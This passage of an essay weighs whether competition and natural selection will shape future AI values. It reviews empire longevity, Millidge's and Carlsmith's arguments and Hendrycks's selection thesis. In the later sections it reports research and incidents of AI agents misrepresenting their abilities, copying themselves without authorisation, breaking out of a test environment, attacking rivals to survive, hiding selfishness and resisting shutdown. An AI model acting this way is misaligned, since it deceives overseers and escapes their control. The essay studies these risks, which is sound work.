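The evidence on states is more favourable to Hanson, though it depends heavily on historians' definitions. Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600 fit the pattern expected from a constant risk of ending, with an average of about 220 years. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same pattern among 168 empires, with an average of 298 years. His curve implies that about six of them should have lasted at least 1,000 years, and at least five did.

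By contrast, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) that, among 324 premodern states in the MOROS database, the risk of ending rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they found a similar pattern among 291 polities in another database, Seshat.

Their explanation is that states gradually lose the ability to recover from shocks. Tim Kohler, one of the team, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States may be an example. They went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and Resilience reports that each recovery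 was slower than the one before.

A mixture of sturdy and fragile states could not produce this rise in risk, because the early loss of fragile states makes the average risk fall. But the choice of cases might produce it. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts a polity as a state only if its institutions could function without the ruler's charisma. This rule excludes empires that fell apart when their founder died, which makes young states look safer than they were. The agreement with Seshat is only partly reassuring, because Seshat was one of Kemp's sources.

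Researchers also disagree about what counts as a state and what counts as its end. MOROS includes changes of dynasty as ends, along with Rome's change from republic to empire. Ciliberti's data list each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire but the Roman Empire as one, despite its coups. His five longest-lived empires include Venice and Elam, in what is now Iran. Kemp left out both, along with 28 other polities whose dates or statehood were in doubt.

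None of these studies found that states generally become less likely to end as they age, as MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires. If the risk is constant and empires last 298 years on average, an empire has about a 28% chance of ending in any given century. That chance would have to be roughly 4,000 times lower for an empire to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

### How long cultural traits last

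Values can outlive governments. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), compared 325 German towns that had Jewish communities both in the Middle Ages and between the world wars. When the Black Death arrived in 1348–50, people in many of these towns accused the Jews of poisoning wells and murdered them. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in the towns where this had happened as in the others, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was one and a half times as high. Many of the towns had almost no Jewish residents for centuries in between.

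The link was weaker in northern cities that belonged to the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading alliance, in southern trading cities, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Voigtländer and Voth think hatred persisted partly because few people moved between small towns, so parents and neighbours could pass it on undisturbed.

This is one of the best-known results in a large literature on historical persistence, and that literature has faced strong statistical criticism. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so a few hundred towns may provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence. Conley and Kelly (2024) demonstrated the problem in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* by simulating 250 towns, each with two unrelated characteristics that varied across the map about as smoothly as real data do. A common test found a false link between the characteristics in 38% of the simulations, when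 it should have found one in about 5%.

They then reanalysed 30 persistence studies from leading journals with methods that allow for this. Only two of the effects remained significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. Kelly had already found in *Understanding Persistence* that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the effects in 25 such studies by more than half. Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove any individual study. They think the effects of history may be huge or trivial, and that the available data can't show which.

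Voigtländer and Voth's result, even if correct, is about differences between towns, and towns can keep their places in a ranking while attitudes change everywhere. Voigtländer and Voth note that attitudes to homosexuality, working women and premarital sex have changed radically since the 1960s.

Six centuries is also short compared with the periods this debate concerns. For a correlation of 0.1 to remain after 24 generations, each generation's attitudes would have to correlate with the previous generation's at about 0.91, if nothing else linked them. That is very faithful transmission for human beings. At the same rate, the correlation would be practically zero after 10,000 years.

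### What the records imply for exact copies

Companies have to replace their staff, states their rulers, and towns their inhabitants. Agents that could copy themselves exactly would avoid many of the resulting changes, so nobody can estimate their risk of failure from these records. It would help to know how many past states fell for reasons that exact copying would remove, such as disputes over succession, but MOROS doesn't record why each state ended. Kemp hopes to add the causes later.

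The two largest studies of states point to different causes of their fall. Scheffer and colleagues emphasise a loss of resilience within the state. Better copying might prevent some of that loss. Ciliberti thinks large empires more often fall to rare external shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. Perfect copies of a ruler would not stop an invasion, but a world government would have no neighbours to invade it.

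Ciliberti also suggests why an empire that has lasted for centuries is no safer than a new one. Its rivals keep adapting, so it has to keep adapting to hold its position. Every company and state in these databases had competitors, so their records are reasonable evidence that one power among many will not last, but much weaker evidence about a power with no rivals.

Software is a closer comparison for a digital ruler. People stop using an old program when their machines or needs change, even if every bit of it is intact. A digital ruler that preserved itself perfectly would have the same problem whenever its circumstances changed. It could try to prevent such changes, but it could not stop the Sun from ageing or aliens from arriving.

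## The view that competition can itself produce worthwhile values

If no ruler can hold power permanently, competition will keep shaping whatever minds exist. This alarms Bostrom and Alexander, but Beren Millidge points out that competition also produced the values they want to protect.

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) contrasts a future controlled by a single AI with one in which many AIs of roughly similar power compete and cooperate for a long time. He leans weakly towards thinking that no AI will improve itself fast enough to outpace all its rivals.

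He has himself made the usual argument against a world of many AIs, that competition and value drift would leave few AIs serving human interests. But a single ruling AI must have the right values from the start, whereas with many AIs people could learn from their mistakes. A few dangerous AIs might also do only limited damage, as criminals do today, if attack is no easier than defence and most other AIs are well disposed.

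### Where kindness came from

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a December 2025 talk, Millidge observes that humans, like every other species, evolved under harsh competition for limited resources. He concludes that any theory implying that such competition destroys everything people value must be wrong somewhere. Bostrom could reply that the conditions under which evolution produced kind creatures may not last. Millidge's argument therefore needs to explain what those conditions were, and he spends most of the talk trying to do so.

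Millidge begins with plankton, which live in a nearly uniform ocean and compete intensely, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Organisms have limited energy, so none can be the best at everything, and each new species creates openings for others. When one species becomes very common, others also gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. This is frequency-dependent selection, the same process that limits the hawks in the Hawk-Dove game. It explains why competition can preserve variety, but plankton presumably have no values, so kindness needs a further explanation.

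Millidge's explanation is that cooperation is a powerful way to compete. A group that works together can defeat individuals who fight one another. Affection helps animals form alliances with those who will help them in trouble. Anger and envy move them to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful, and curiosity and play make them explore. Many mammals besides humans show something like these drives. Human societies have added abstract values such as duty, justice and liberalism, which let large groups cooperate. Each generation has refined these values and taught them to the next. Millidge thinks a society of AIs might invent similar values for the same reasons.

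One reader of Millidge's talk thought he expected too much convergence. Evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another reader noted that affection ranges from simply associating a companion with food to a richer kind that includes grooming, loyalty and pleasure in someone's company. Competition may reliably produce the simple kind without the kind that people care about.

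### What the argument requires

Millidge lists six conditions under which cooperative values tend to evolve. He doubts that AI systems will meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems might differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roughly equal power | The rest can band together against a bully | One AI might become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from cooperation | Agents with completely opposed goals have nothing to offer each other | An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have less to trade than people, who want many things |
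| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to deter or punish cheats | AIs might read each other's minds, which would make cheating impossible and those values unnecessary |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats pay for it later | AIs might remember every offence forever |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate and organise | AIs might exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Agents rely on general rules, such as "do not steal" | AIs might work out in each case whether stealing pays |

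Millidge thinks AIs might cooperate much more than people do, because they would remember and communicate better. But they might do so without anything a moral philosopher would call values. An AI that was ready to betray an ally whenever it calculated that betrayal would benefit it might never find such a moment, and a society of such AIs would look civilised from outside.

The standard model of reputation is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each in a round where both cooperate and 1 each where both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round there is a 90% chance of another. One player uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Against this player, someone who always cooperates will score 30 on average, while someone who always cheats will score 14. If the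 chance of another round is only 10%, always cheating scores more, with an average of 5.1 compared with 3.3 for always cooperating.

The best strategy depends on the opponent, so Millidge goes too far in calling a forgiving version of tit-for-tat the optimal strategy. Against someone who always cooperates, cheating every time works better.

### Those who cannot retaliate

Equal power matters a great deal in the same model. If one player is too weak to punish the other, the stronger player can take 5 points in every round, for an average total of 50, compared with 30 for cooperating. Longer games and better memories don't help the weak player, who still can't respond to the offences it remembers.

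Millidge observes that an entity can be more powerful than any other without being more powerful than all the others together. If one AI has 20% of all power and 80 others have 1% each, any 21 of the others can outmatch it by combining. Being able to form such coalitions protects the 80, but it may do nothing for humans. If humans had a thousandth of all power between them, a coalition would gain almost nothing by including them, and its members might do better by dividing up what humans owned.

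In the discussion of the talk, one reader objected that competition produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that humans' treatment of other animals is not encouraging. This is the most serious problem for anyone who hopes that competition among AIs will turn out well for people. Another reader expected humans to die out in such a world before the interesting cooperation began, because our habit of cooperating even when it doesn't benefit us would make us easy to exploit.

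Millidge had already conceded much of this when he mostly agreed with another reader that no natural force systematically produces goodness, a position Carlsmith calls "deep atheism". He claims only that competition can produce goodness, and that it did so in human evolution. He thinks many starting points may lead to cooperation, but he accepts that this cooperation need not include humans or result in values we would consider good.

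People are sometimes kind to those who can't repay them. They rescue injured birds and pass laws against animal cruelty, though they also kill tens of billions of animals a year for food. If Millidge is right that values are rough rules that save us from calculating every case, some of this kindness may exist because the rules are rough. A person who feels sympathy for anything that cries will feel it for a lamb as well as for a neighbour's child. An AI that could work out exactly whose goodwill was worth having would not make that mistake, so the AIs with the most computing power would be the greatest threat to the weak.

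Millidge tentatively suggests that people give good values to as many AIs as possible, so that those AIs will join forces against any that want to turn the world into paperclips. He thinks the AIs' values need not be identical, provided that they overlap in ways that are decent for humans. He also hopes that devices connecting brains to computers will let people take part in the AIs' society. The first two suggestions would improve the odds of a good outcome, but they depend on what people put into the AIs at the start, so they are not cases of competition producing good values by itself.

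### Friends and allies

Another reader argued that Millidge had confused caring about a friend with finding friendship useful. Evolution made people care about their friends for their own sake, and they can't easily reason themselves out of it. A habit adopted because it works is much easier to give up. The reader had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched as soon as someone suggested a better one. An AI that had learned to be friendly because it was useful could drop the habit just as easily. It would not be a real friend any more than an AI that reconsidered the question every day, though it might betray its allies slightly later.

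If this is right, limited computing power protects values less than Millidge supposes. People of very modest intelligence use thousands of such habits and revise them easily.

The objection is weaker against values that people learn and then come to hold for their own sake. People have died for religious freedom, though nobody is born believing in it. Millidge thinks human values come largely from culture, and language models already understand them well because they have learned from what people write. An AI could perhaps come to care about justice in the way people do. But an AI can understand a value without holding it, and one that did care about justice would still have to compete with others that only pretended to.

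Like Bostrom, one reader gave the example of corporations. They have reputations and make agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. Behaviour that resembles trust or affection would therefore be poor evidence that AIs had anything worth preserving.

### Minds that merge

AIs might also stop being separate competitors. Millidge argues that no ancient empire conquered the whole world, even though each conquest supplied the means for the next, because a pharaoh had to send generals who might want his throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. The result might be vast "super-minds" made up of many smaller ones, as animals are made up of cells, and perhaps eventually a single mind that had absorbed all the rest.

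Millidge is fairly hopeful about the values of such a mind, because others would join only if it offered them something they wanted. He compares the mind to liberalism, which attracted people with very different beliefs and helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Carlsmith warns that a century or so of success for liberal societies is very little evidence about which political systems compete best.

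The argument about joining also has a gap, because voluntary merging produces values that reflect the bargaining power of those who join, whether or not those values are good. As a reader pointed out, if a super-mind wants paperclips and a newcomer with 1% of the bargaining power wants staples, they can merge into a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Both may be better off than if they had stayed apart.

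### What a world of locusts would contain

Carlsmith thinks that even if competition favours agents that want only power and growth ("locusts"), the result would be more sophisticated than the grey goo of mindless replicators people often imagine. Locusts would need spaceships and would keep trying to become more intelligent. An audience member suggested that a clever locust might release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith accepted that this could work for a while, but thought that with enough competition, agents that could solve new problems would probably do better.

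His general worry is that when something selects very strongly for power, power will eventually diverge from whatever people value, even if the two were correlated beforehand. Whether that happens depends on why they were correlated. Suppose power and goodness both follow bell curves across possible minds, with a correlation of 0.5. The most powerful mind in a million would still, on average, be better than about 99% of the others. But if goodness uses up resources, so that a mind can always gain some power by giving up some goodness, the most powerful mind will have no goodness left. So the outcome for each thing people value depends on whether a mind has to give up power to have it.

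Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any intelligent agent that can model itself and the world is conscious to some degree. If so, self-promoting "locusts" would be conscious too. But if unconscious minds can do the same work with fewer resources, the result is the society Bostrom describes, with nobody there to benefit.

The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin (1955), in *The Phenomenon of Man*, held that consciousness is an effect of organised complexity, which would make consciousness very hard to lose. In his introduction to the book, the biologist Julian Huxley suggested that complexity may be necessary for a mind but not sufficient. A civilisation could then become more complex without becoming more conscious.

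Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure. Pleasure might be closely connected to getting what one wants, and locusts would still have wants. But they would also fight wars, and many would presumably fail to get what they want. If the losers suffered more than the winners enjoyed life, it would be better if locusts were not conscious. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about a world of locusts as they do about nature today, which some see as a mix of good and bad and others find hard to like.

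Some people hope beauty would survive competition because they think it is just good design, as in a gazelle. Carlsmith replies that missiles are not that beautiful and that factories are only okay. Cooperation is more likely to survive, since even a self-promoting entity, or "locust", can gain from allies, but he does not expect locusts to be nice to the weak.

Of the things we value, variety may be the most likely to survive competition. A universe full of identical paperclips seems bleak partly because it is repetitive, whereas locusts might keep inventing new strategies to beat one another. Competitive ability also need not form a single ranking. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, so neither eliminates the other. This agrees with Millidge's point about plankton. Variety could still disappear, though, if every place were much the same or one design won everywhere.

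An audience member asked whether locusts might have other good things that humans have never thought of. Carlsmith replied that any specific thing is unlikely to appear by accident, so there would have to be some reason why power tended to produce it. He is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. But he thinks it is plausible enough that such a world would be terrible for people not to simply let it happen.

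### Good by whose standards

Millidge hopes that the winners may have values that people today would recognise and approve of. This prediction could turn out to be false.

Teilhard de Chardin made a far stronger prediction in *The Phenomenon of Man*, where he describes love as a force present in some form in all matter, drawing minds together towards a final union that he calls the Omega Point. In *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization*, he treats living beings as the aim of evolution rather than a by-product of it. He admits that modern attempts to organise people collectively had ended in enslavement, and blames this on their having united people for material reasons instead of through love. He is still confident in the outcome because he believes that Omega already exists and is pulling the world towards it, so someone who doesn't believe this has little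 reason to share his confidence.

It is much easier to show that the winners themselves will approve of the result. Another of Carlsmith's listeners pointed out that markets reward those who give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has money. An unconscious AI that wanted staples could trade with one that wanted paperclips, and new factories would satisfy them both. Only someone who thinks it is good to satisfy any preference, even a sadist's, has to consider this good. Even the winners might not approve if they had wasted most of what they wanted in fighting over it.

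A few writers have gone further and made success itself the standard. *Darwin Unit* (2004), a set of humanities lecture notes, quotes the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer's claim that all evil comes from creatures being badly adapted to their conditions, and therefore tends to disappear. By that standard, nothing would be wrong with a locust perfectly adapted to burning galaxies. The sociologist William Graham Sumner made the more modest claim that the pressure of population on food had produced every advance in civilisation. Someone could accept this and still think the pressure is a misfortune, as Sumner's own account of the poverty and misery it causes might suggest.

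The philosopher Nick Land holds the most extreme version of this view in the current debate. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his attack on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Land objects that the thesis places values outside intelligence. He holds that the only final goals that matter are the drives nearly any advanced AI would have, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. In his view, nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating something useful. Carlsmith reports that Land regards the pursuit of power for its own sake as the purpose of capitalism, and so as already at work in society.

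Land is right that many agents would share these drives, but the reason is that self-preservation and resources help with almost any goal. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to acquire metal to make them, but that doesn't give it a reason to stop wanting paperclips. Even if agents that pursued power for its own sake always won, that would not make power worth pursuing for its own sake, just as killing every mammal would not make Bostrom's plague good. Parents may love their children because that love once helped children survive, but they still love their children for their own sake.

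## Does natural selection apply to agents that are designed?

Engineers deliberately build AI systems, test them and decide which ones to release, whereas nobody planned the evolution of human love or loyalty. It therefore isn't obvious that natural selection will shape AI systems at all. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that it will. He claims that selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it usually favours selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, any altruistic AIs that developers manage to build will lose ground to less altruistic ones.

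### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. By this definition, he says, an AI often behaves selfishly when it takes over somebody's job. The definition is so broad that it might also apply to a combine harvester that replaces farm workers. Most of his argument is therefore about how AIs will behave, and doesn't show that they will be self-promoting entities, which pursue survival or growth as an end.

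He defends that stronger claim only briefly. He expects that if some AIs can edit their own values, those that come to value only their own propagation will outcompete the rest. He calls this "fitness convergence". It resembles Hanson's prediction that our descendants will value having descendants and little else.

Hendrycks thinks AI development will easily meet Lewontin's conditions. Users adapt AIs to different jobs, so the systems vary. Developers build new systems from old ones, or reuse their data and designs, so each generation resembles the last. Companies copy whatever succeeds and abandon the rest. Because software changes quickly, millions of generations might pass within a human lifetime.

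Being useful helps an AI spread, but so does merely seeming useful or being hard to switch off. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AIs never to break the law, while less scrupulous rivals tell theirs not to get caught. The rivals' AIs have more options, so they will generally do better.

He sees signs that competition is already making AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. The neural networks that replaced such programs are far more capable and far harder to understand. This is a good example of developers giving up a safety property for performance, but a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

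Evolution has also produced altruism, and Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for it. Reciprocity would not protect people once they had little to offer in return, a problem that Millidge's readers also raised. Kin selection favours helping a relative when r × b > c, where r is their relatedness, b the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper. For exact copies r is 1, so an AI would help its copies whenever they gained more than it lost. Between AIs and humans r is practically zero. Competition between groups would not protect people either if all-AI groups did better than groups that included people.

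Highly intelligent AIs might instead reason their way to morality. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them. If each of these independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be a 49% chance that at least one was false.

He has more hope for safeguards that people would have to create, such as better training objectives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions in which cooperative AIs unite against exploitative ones. He therefore thinks design can counteract selection, but doubts it will if companies and armies are racing each other.

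### Dogs and their breeders

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that this doesn't show AI systems will become selfish, because the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit their temperaments and differ in how many puppies they have. But for many breeds, people chose which dogs reproduced, and they made the dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or stopping them from breeding.

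According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad one, which includes dog breeding, to show that AIs will undergo it. But his prediction that they will be selfish relies on a narrower one, blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what survives. Hendrycks discusses the difference in an appendix but says it has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether evolution happens, but they argue that it greatly affects what evolves.

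On one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with slightly different copies of itself. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill.

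Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is also less Darwinian than biological evolution because engineers can redesign a system from scratch and companies borrow ideas from their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. Borrowing is weaker evidence for their view than redesign, because a trait that companies can copy from their rivals may spread faster than one that only passes from parent to offspring.

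### Traits that nobody chose

Even if people choose every AI system, competition between companies might produce AIs that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines depend on passengers who want to fly safely, and the security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power has also become much safer. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has more uses and its workings are hard to understand, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness.

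Airlines have a strong incentive to be safe because everyone notices a crash, but other traits can spread without attracting attention. Charles Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed just by keeping the animals they like. Boudry and Friederich mention unconscious selection but don't develop the idea, although it may describe the AI market best.

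Suppose customers each year give up 10% of the AI systems that are easy to cancel, but only 5% of those their businesses rely on. If the two kinds otherwise spread equally fast, the ratio of the second kind to the first doubles about every 13 years. The economy would fill with systems that are hard to switch off without any customer having chosen that outcome, even though each customer's decisions were deliberate.

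Deliberate breeding can fail too. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry criticised the paper for exaggerating how close ecosystem scenarios are. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an AI fails disastrously in one situation out of a million, testers who try 10,000 situations have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

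Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But they weren't trying to breed dogs that were smarter than they were. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that people will probably select AIs for cognitive capacity, which may weaken human control.

A clever AI might also notice what its designers wanted and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For selection to produce selfishness, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers stopping it. That is a fair point about where selfishness comes from, but selection needs only a little selfish behaviour to start with, and AIs could have picked that up from human writing.

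### When breeding becomes blind selection

Domestic animals go feral when they regain control of their own reproduction. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that this happens even though domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild. An escaped AI would have to buy or steal computing power. It would evolve only if it kept copying itself and the copies met Lewontin's conditions.

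Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs competing in this way would be a grave danger. They disagree with Müller and colleagues mostly about how near that danger is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They say these abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible, even though evolution did not produce them. One reader of Boudry's essay mentioned an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That was a serious failure of control but not an example of selection, which requires a population of varying descendants. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

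AIs might also take over from human breeders by designing their own successors. Boudry and Friederich don't consider this blind selection, because intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution and have no reason to leave it to chance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which models the speed of Darwinian and self-directed evolution, suggests that such planning may not be very reassuring, because more capable AIs may simply arrive sooner at the behaviour that a mistaken objective favours.

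Planning by each AI also doesn't give anyone control over the whole population, so selection at that level can still be unplanned. If a thousand AIs carefully design successors that share their values, the fastest-growing lines will come to predominate unless the AIs agree to limit growth.

### An experiment with bankrupt agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested how selection could change AI agents that had no information about it. Each population had twenty agents running on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. In each of 25 rounds, all twenty attempted the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

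Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The model did the rewording with no information about what made an agent profitable.

In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, they paid nothing for mistakes but one unit for each token, or small chunk of text, that they wrote, and they could afford only 100 tokens per problem. A neutral version had no money, and the experimenters removed two agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

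| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round | Original prompts with surviving descendants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for mistakes | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Charging for tokens made the agents nearly useless, although it did not directly penalize accuracy. The model usually has to write out its working to get these problems right, so selecting for brevity also selected for wrong answers. By the end, prompts in this market contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

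The neutral version makes these results convincing. In it, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without selection, apparently because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewords them. The rise was not statistically significant, but a similar tendency could explain about half of the 57-point rise in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, selection had to overcome this tendency.

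Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfish AIs will have an advantage as long as people select AIs by criteria that are opposed or unrelated to those of blind selection. The experiment gives a reason to worry about unrelated criteria, because selecting for one trait also changes the traits correlated with it, whether or not anyone cares about them. Nobody knows whether selfishness is correlated with something customers pay for, such as persistence.

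Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of task, and their agents never interacted. Selection changed only the agents' prompts, not the underlying model. Much like Spiegelman's RNA, some prompts took over whole populations without containing any wish to survive.

### Cooperation across generations

Agents can also pass on strategies for dealing with each other. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one agent could give resources to another, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, but donors could see some of how the recipient had treated others, so agents could benefit from a reputation for generosity. After 12 rounds, the half with the most resources survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own.

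Vallinder and Hughes found that over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. They ran each model five times, and two of the Claude groups failed to become cooperative. In the first generation, agents in those two groups gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. With so few runs the difference may be a coincidence, but one would expect it if cooperating benefits an agent only once enough others cooperate.

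The same survival rule had opposite effects on different models. Selection may not even have caused the rise in cooperation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that the models may simply have been inclined to revise strategies in those directions, and they ran no neutral version of the experiment to check this. The agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it.

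Pilgrim and colleagues describe another experiment in which agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Deception spread because individual agents changed their behaviour, without selection between agents.

### Survival behaviour without selection

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to live and could search for it, share it, reproduce, or kill others for theirs. Nobody gave the agents a goal, but when energy was plentiful they reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially.

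In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When GPT-4o was also told that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 16.7%.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. All the rates in the test are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and wording. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. A difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect. The instructions also told agents that they would die without energy and that they could "attack and kill" others to get it, which might lead a model trained on human writing to follow a familiar story about killing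 to survive.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' behaviour to that training. People often write about staying alive, and models trained on that writing learn to reason in the same way. Selection within the simulation is a poor explanation, because the agents fought and reproduced from the start and had no differences in inherited instructions for selection to act on.

Boudry makes a similar distinction between real deception and its imitation. A moth's misleading wing pattern exists because it helped the moth's ancestors reproduce. He argues that a language model only imitates deceptive people, since its propagation doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. This goes too far, because if users prefer a model that flatters them, and its developers train the next model to behave similarly, the flattery's success helps it spread.

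### How to recognise selection

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates selection from other causes of change:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄

Here z measures some trait of an agent, such as whether it resists being shut down, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z from one generation to the next. An agent leaves w successors, and w̄ is the average of w over the population. The difference in z between an agent and its successors is δ. The first term, which depends on the covariance between the trait and the number of successors, is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of changes made in copying or retraining, averaged (E) over the population.

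Suppose half of all AIs resist shutdown. If those AIs leave 1.2 successors each and the others leave one, and all copies are exact, the share that resists rises to 54.5%. If instead every AI leaves one successor, but retraining makes one in eleven successors of the non-resisting AIs resist, the share also rises to 54.5%. The share alone therefore doesn't show whether the rise came from unequal numbers of successors or from retraining.

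To tell them apart, investigators would need to know which systems descended from which. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and merged models. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends tracing changes that affect safety from each system to its successors, and measuring how unsafe behaviour spreads through a population.

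Even a large first term would not rule out design, because deliberate breeding also makes some systems leave more successors than others. The records would also have to show why developers kept each system. The clearest sign of unplanned selection would be a trait that kept spreading because systems with it left more successors, even while developers were trying to remove it.

Showing that selection had changed the AIs' motives would be harder, because an AI might resist shutdown only to finish its work. Investigators could test this by offering to replace it with a system that would do the work better. An AI that cared only about the work should accept, while one that valued its own survival might refuse.

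Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials, though it always obeyed when the route was safe. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed in every trial. But an agent might refuse simply because dying on the way would stop it from getting the treasure. Before concluding that selection made an AI refuse to be replaced, investigators would also have to show that the AI's ancestors accepted replacement, that those more inclined to refuse left more successors, and that descendants of the same ancestors did not change in the same way without selection.

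## Can agents with other aims match those that only expand?

Christiano's case for patience requires that an altruist can expand as fast as agents that only want to expand, then pursue her own aim later. The debate is about how often she could do this and how much she would have left by then.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019) makes this idea precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He considers an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it, which people need because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

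The assumption supports an argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can do as well as the AI, the groups and the AI all end up with equal influence, and humans keep 99% of the total.

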